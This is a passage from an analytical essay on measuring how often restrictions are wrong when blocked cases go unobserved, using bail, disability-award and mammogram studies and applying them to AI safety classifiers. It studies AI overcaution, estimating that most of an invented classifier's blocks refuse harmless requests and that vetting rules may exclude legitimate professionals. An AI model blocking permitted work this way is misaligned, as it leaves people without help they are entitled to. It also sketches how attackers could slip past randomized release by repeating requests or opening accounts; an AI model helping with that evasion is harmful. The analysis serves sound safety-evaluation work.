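An analyst who assumes nothing about the restricted cases has to allow for every possibility, as with the unchecked patients in the heart-scan study. In the bail example, between 6 and 46 of the 100 defendants would have failed to appear, and the share of detentions that were unnecessary could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Suppose, generously, that the operator of the invented programme has found all 100 of its misses but assumes nothing about how many of its 10,890 blocks were right. The refusal rate already limits the programme's false positive rate to 1.09%. But its false negative rate could be anything from 0.9% to 100%, because anywhere from none to all of its blocks could be wrong.

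Knowing the base rate from another source narrows these ranges a lot. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Without any assumptions about the other women, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 1.5% to about 50%. According to national statistics, the rate is about 2%, so the rate among the women without a mammogram would be only about 1%.

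If the operator of the invented programme knew that one request in 1,000 was harmful, it could subtract its 100 misses from the 1,000 harmful requests. The other 900 must have been blocked, so the operator could correctly conclude that 92% of its blocks were wrong. If it knew only that the number of harmful requests was between 500 and 2,000, it could conclude that between 83% and 96% of its blocks were wrong.

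Knowing the base rate helps much less with estimating misses. An operator that knew the base rate but had found only six of its misses would estimate that 91% of its blocks were wrong, which is nearly right. But it would estimate its recall at 99.4%, when the true figure is 90%. AI companies also have no equivalent of national cancer statistics. If they estimated the base rate with their own classifiers, the classifiers' errors would carry over into the estimate.

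### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Differences in strictness between reviewers can show what some restricted cases would have done. Suppose an operator assigns cases at random to two reviewers, so that both get the same mix. The strict reviewer releases 80% of cases, and 0.5% of those prove harmful. The lenient reviewer releases 90%, and 0.8% of those prove harmful. The table shows the results if each reviewer gets 10,000 cases.

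| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 8,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful among those released | 40 | 72 | 32 |

The lenient reviewer released 1,000 more cases, and 32 more of them were harmful. So 3.2% of the extra cases were harmful, and about 97% of the strict reviewer's extra blocks were wrong. In general, if the two reviewers release shares S and L of their cases, and shares s and l of those releases prove harmful, then:

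harmful share of the extra releases = (L × l − S × s) / (L − S)

This result describes only the borderline cases. The strict reviewer blocked 2,000 cases, and the lenient reviewer would have blocked 1,000 of those too. Nobody knows how those 1,000 would have turned out, so the share of the strict reviewer's blocks that were wrong could be anywhere from 48% to 98%. That range is half as wide as zero to 100%.

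Borderline blocks are also more likely to be wrong than the rest. Suppose the operator of the invented programme applies a looser threshold to a random half of its users. For every million requests, the looser threshold allows 5,000 that the original would block, and 20 of those are harmful. The comparison would correctly show that 99.6% of those 5,000 blocks were wrong. But the figure is 92% for all the programme's blocks, and only 85% for the blocks that remain under the looser threshold.

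The method assumes that cases are assigned to reviewers at random. If managers send the most suspicious cases to the strict reviewer, the two reviewers' results aren't comparable. It also assumes that harm is detected. If only half of it is, the harmful share of the extra releases is 6.4%, not 3.2%. In the invented programme, where the operator traces only 6% of misses, the 20 extra harmful requests would lead to about one extra report. The sample also has to be large. With 10,000 cases per reviewer, the 95% confidence interval around 3.2% runs from about 1% to 5%, and with 1,000 cases each it would include zero.

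The assumption most likely to fail is that the lenient reviewer releases everything the strict one would, plus more. This is true if reviewers differ only in strictness, but they may also differ in skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied this in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using radiologists who check chest X-rays for pneumonia. Missed cases often come to light because the patient gets worse and returns. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in strictness.

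Chan and colleagues argue that less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily because they know they may miss something and regard a miss as worse than a needless diagnosis. These radiologists still miss more real cases. The researchers estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

With data like these, the formula gives an impossible answer. If the lenient reviewer released 9,000 cases with 30 harmful ones and the strict reviewer released 8,000 with 40, the harmful share of the extra releases would be −1%. The analyst can at least tell from this that something is wrong, but smaller differences in skill can make the estimate wrong without making it impossible. Suppose the strict reviewer could have released 9,000 cases with only 60 harmful ones, instead of the lenient reviewer's 72. The formula would give 3.2%, but only 2% of the extra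 cases released by loosening the strict reviewer's standard would be harmful.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in strictness to test whether an algorithm would decide better than people. Their method, contraction, starts with the cases that the most lenient reviewer released, because their outcomes are known. The algorithm then blocks the riskiest of these until it has released as few as a stricter reviewer did. In the example, it would block 1,000 of the lenient reviewer's 9,000 releases. If fewer than 40 of the remaining 8,000 proved harmful, the algorithm would have done better than the strict reviewer at the same level of strictness. An AI company could use this method to compare a new classifier with its human reviewers, but the result wouldn't give the total error rate of either.

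### A second signal of the truth

Another approach is to find a separate measure of the truth that covers the people who were refused. Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust (2004), in *How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award*, did this for US disability benefits, which go to people whose health prevents them from doing substantial work. They used a university survey that asks older Americans whether a health condition prevents them from working at all. The study compared the answers of people who had applied for benefits between 1992 and 1996 with the government's final decisions, including any appeals. It estimated that about 20% of the people awarded benefits were not disabled and that about 60% of those refused were disabled.

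Here a refusal is the restriction, and refusing a disabled person is a false positive. The table applies the rounded estimates to 100 applicants.

| | Disabled | Not disabled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Awarded benefits | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Although 60% of refusals were wrong, the false positive rate is only 20%, because most disabled applicants got their benefits. The false negative rate is 60%, because 15 of the 25 applicants who could work got benefits as well. (The study's own figures for these two rates are 22% and 62%.)

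Benitez-Silva and colleagues first treated the survey answers as the truth. They then treated both the answers and the official decisions as imperfect signals of a person's true condition, assuming that the two were equally accurate and that neither leaned towards "disabled" or "not disabled". The results hardly changed. When they assumed instead that the government's decisions were considerably more accurate than the applicants' answers, the estimated errors fell to 16% of awards and 52% of refusals.

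The method assumes that neither signal leans one way, which implies that the government awards benefits to about the right number of people. Wrong refusals and wrong awards therefore balance out, as the two 15s in the table do. The study deliberately leaves open whether the government was too strict or too lenient overall, which would be the main question for an AI company accused of blocking too much.

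The estimates also depend on people answering the survey honestly. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate to the government, but survey respondents were promised confidentiality. Among people receiving benefits, 18% said in the survey that they could work, which is hard to explain if they were trying to justify a false claim. Among people with similar health problems, the share who called themselves disabled also roughly matched the share who got benefits.

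But a disagreement between two signals doesn't show which one is wrong. If officials knew things about applicants' health that the survey didn't record, the applicants could have made all the mistakes. Benitez-Silva and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reject it because officials can't observe things like a person's determination to work. That is a good reason to think officials make some mistakes, but a weak reason to think they are only as accurate as the applicants.

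An older study, published in 1969, gives the estimates some support. Teams of five experts, including a doctor and a vocational counsellor, examined 2,454 applicants at home without knowing the official decisions. They disagreed with 48% of the refusals and 19% of the awards. But the government's own audit, published in 1971, found only 22.5% of refusals wrong.

Low and Pistaferri (2019), in *Disability Insurance*, linked the same survey to government records and checked what applicants did after a refusal. Refused applicants can still work, so this outcome can be observed for the people whose cases are in doubt. Among refused women who had said in the survey that they couldn't work, 2% earned more than the programme's limit in the next three years, compared with 19% of other refused women. This suggests that most of the first group had told the truth. Among men, the shares were 12% and 18%,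 a gap that could be due to chance, so the check is weaker support for men's answers.

Appeals may explain part of the gap among women, because people who are appealing have a reason to keep their earnings below the limit. *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process* (2011), NBER's summary of the earlier study, reports that 73% of disabled people appealed against a first refusal, compared with 47% of others.

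Low and Pistaferri also found that the government initially rejected 63% of disabled women but only 39% of disabled men. Their 2019 version put the gap at about 21 percentage points after adjusting for differences in health, occupation and other characteristics. The published version, Low and Pistaferri (2025), puts it at 12.8 points. The gap seems to arise because officials judged women more able to find other work. An average false positive rate can therefore hide large differences between groups.

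### Where AI companies could find such evidence

Classifier updates are the most obvious source. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the model began answering requests the old classifier would have blocked. Anthropic could follow the accounts that sent those requests to learn how many led to misuse. But users and their requests also change over time, so a company would learn more by first applying the new classifier to a random half of its users.

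A retrained classifier may also differ from the old one in skill, as radiologists do, and block some requests that the old one allowed. Keeping the same classifier and changing only the threshold would be cleaner. The company would then know which requests fell between the two thresholds and could study them directly. In the invented programme, reviewers would read 5,000 requests to find the 20 extra misses, which is far more practical than searching 989,110 passes for 100 misses.

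Vetted users are a second source of evidence, because they can do things that are restricted for other people. Anthropic and OpenAI could check how often members of their programmes for security professionals misuse their access. Anthropic keeps members' data by default, so it should be able to detect more misuse than usual. But the members' misuse rate is probably lower than the rate among refused applicants would have been, because the companies admitted people who seemed safe, and people who know they are being watched may behave better.

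Applicants who only just qualified are a better guide to what refused applicants would have done. For example, Anthropic's Red Team Access requires some small testing firms to have been registered as businesses for at least a year. A firm registered for 13 months is probably much like one registered for 11. If almost none of the newest firms in the programme misuse their access, the rule is probably keeping out many harmless ones. But there may be too few such firms to estimate a misuse rate, and the comparison would show nothing about applicants refused for more serious reasons.

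Companies could also check how many refused applicants later report software flaws responsibly or gain a professional certification, neither of which requires access to a particular model. If many do, the company has probably been refusing legitimate professionals. The lack of such a record would prove little, since plenty of honest security work is confidential.

Differences between companies' rules are harder to use because users choose their company. If one company refuses a type of request and another answers it, attackers blocked by the first may move to the second and raise its misuse rate. If the stricter company used that rate to predict how much harm it would cause by loosening its rules, it could overestimate, because some of that harm would only move from one company to the other. The comparison is more useful for judging whether a block prevents anything, because it can show how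 often blocked users get the same help elsewhere.

Open models can provide evidence about whether a company was right to withhold a model. Suppose a company withholds a model because it fears a certain kind of cyberattack, and a year later anyone can download an equally capable one. If no such attacks follow, the fear was probably exaggerated, though the delay may have worked by giving defenders time to fix the weaknesses that attackers would have exploited. If attacks increase, investigators still have to show that the attackers needed the new capability, which was doubtful in the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. This evidence can help judge a particular decision, but companies withhold too few models for it to give an error rate.

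### Releasing blocked requests on purpose

A company could avoid the selection problem by releasing a random sample of the requests it would normally block. In the invented programme, releasing 1% of blocked requests would let through about 100 harmless requests and nine harmful ones. This would be unacceptable for requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, because one successful attack could kill a great many people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

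Random release also lets attackers get through by repeating a request. If each request that would normally be blocked has a 1% chance of being released, someone who sends the same one 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator could instead make one random choice per account and keep to it, but an attacker could open more accounts.

Even then, the operator might learn little about harm, because it traces only 6% of misses. It would have a 57% chance of hearing nothing about any of the nine harmful requests it released, and might then wrongly conclude that every block in the sample had been a mistake. Random release is worth the risk only if the operator can find out what people did with the answers.

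Lifting restrictions at random could be tolerable where a mistake does little damage and the company can monitor the results. For example, a company could answer a random share of borderline questions about school biology, after a separate check for anything related to weapons. It could also leave open a random few of the accounts it would normally ban for minor breaches of its terms, and monitor them closely. Where users already get a weaker fallback model, it could send a random share of low-risk requests to the stronger model and see whether misuse increases.

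For the most serious risks, a company can generate the answer to a blocked request without sending it and ask experts how much it would have helped an attacker. If the answer contains nothing beyond a standard textbook, the block was probably unnecessary, whatever the user intended. If the answer would have helped an attacker significantly, the experts can't tell from it whether the user was a researcher or a terrorist.
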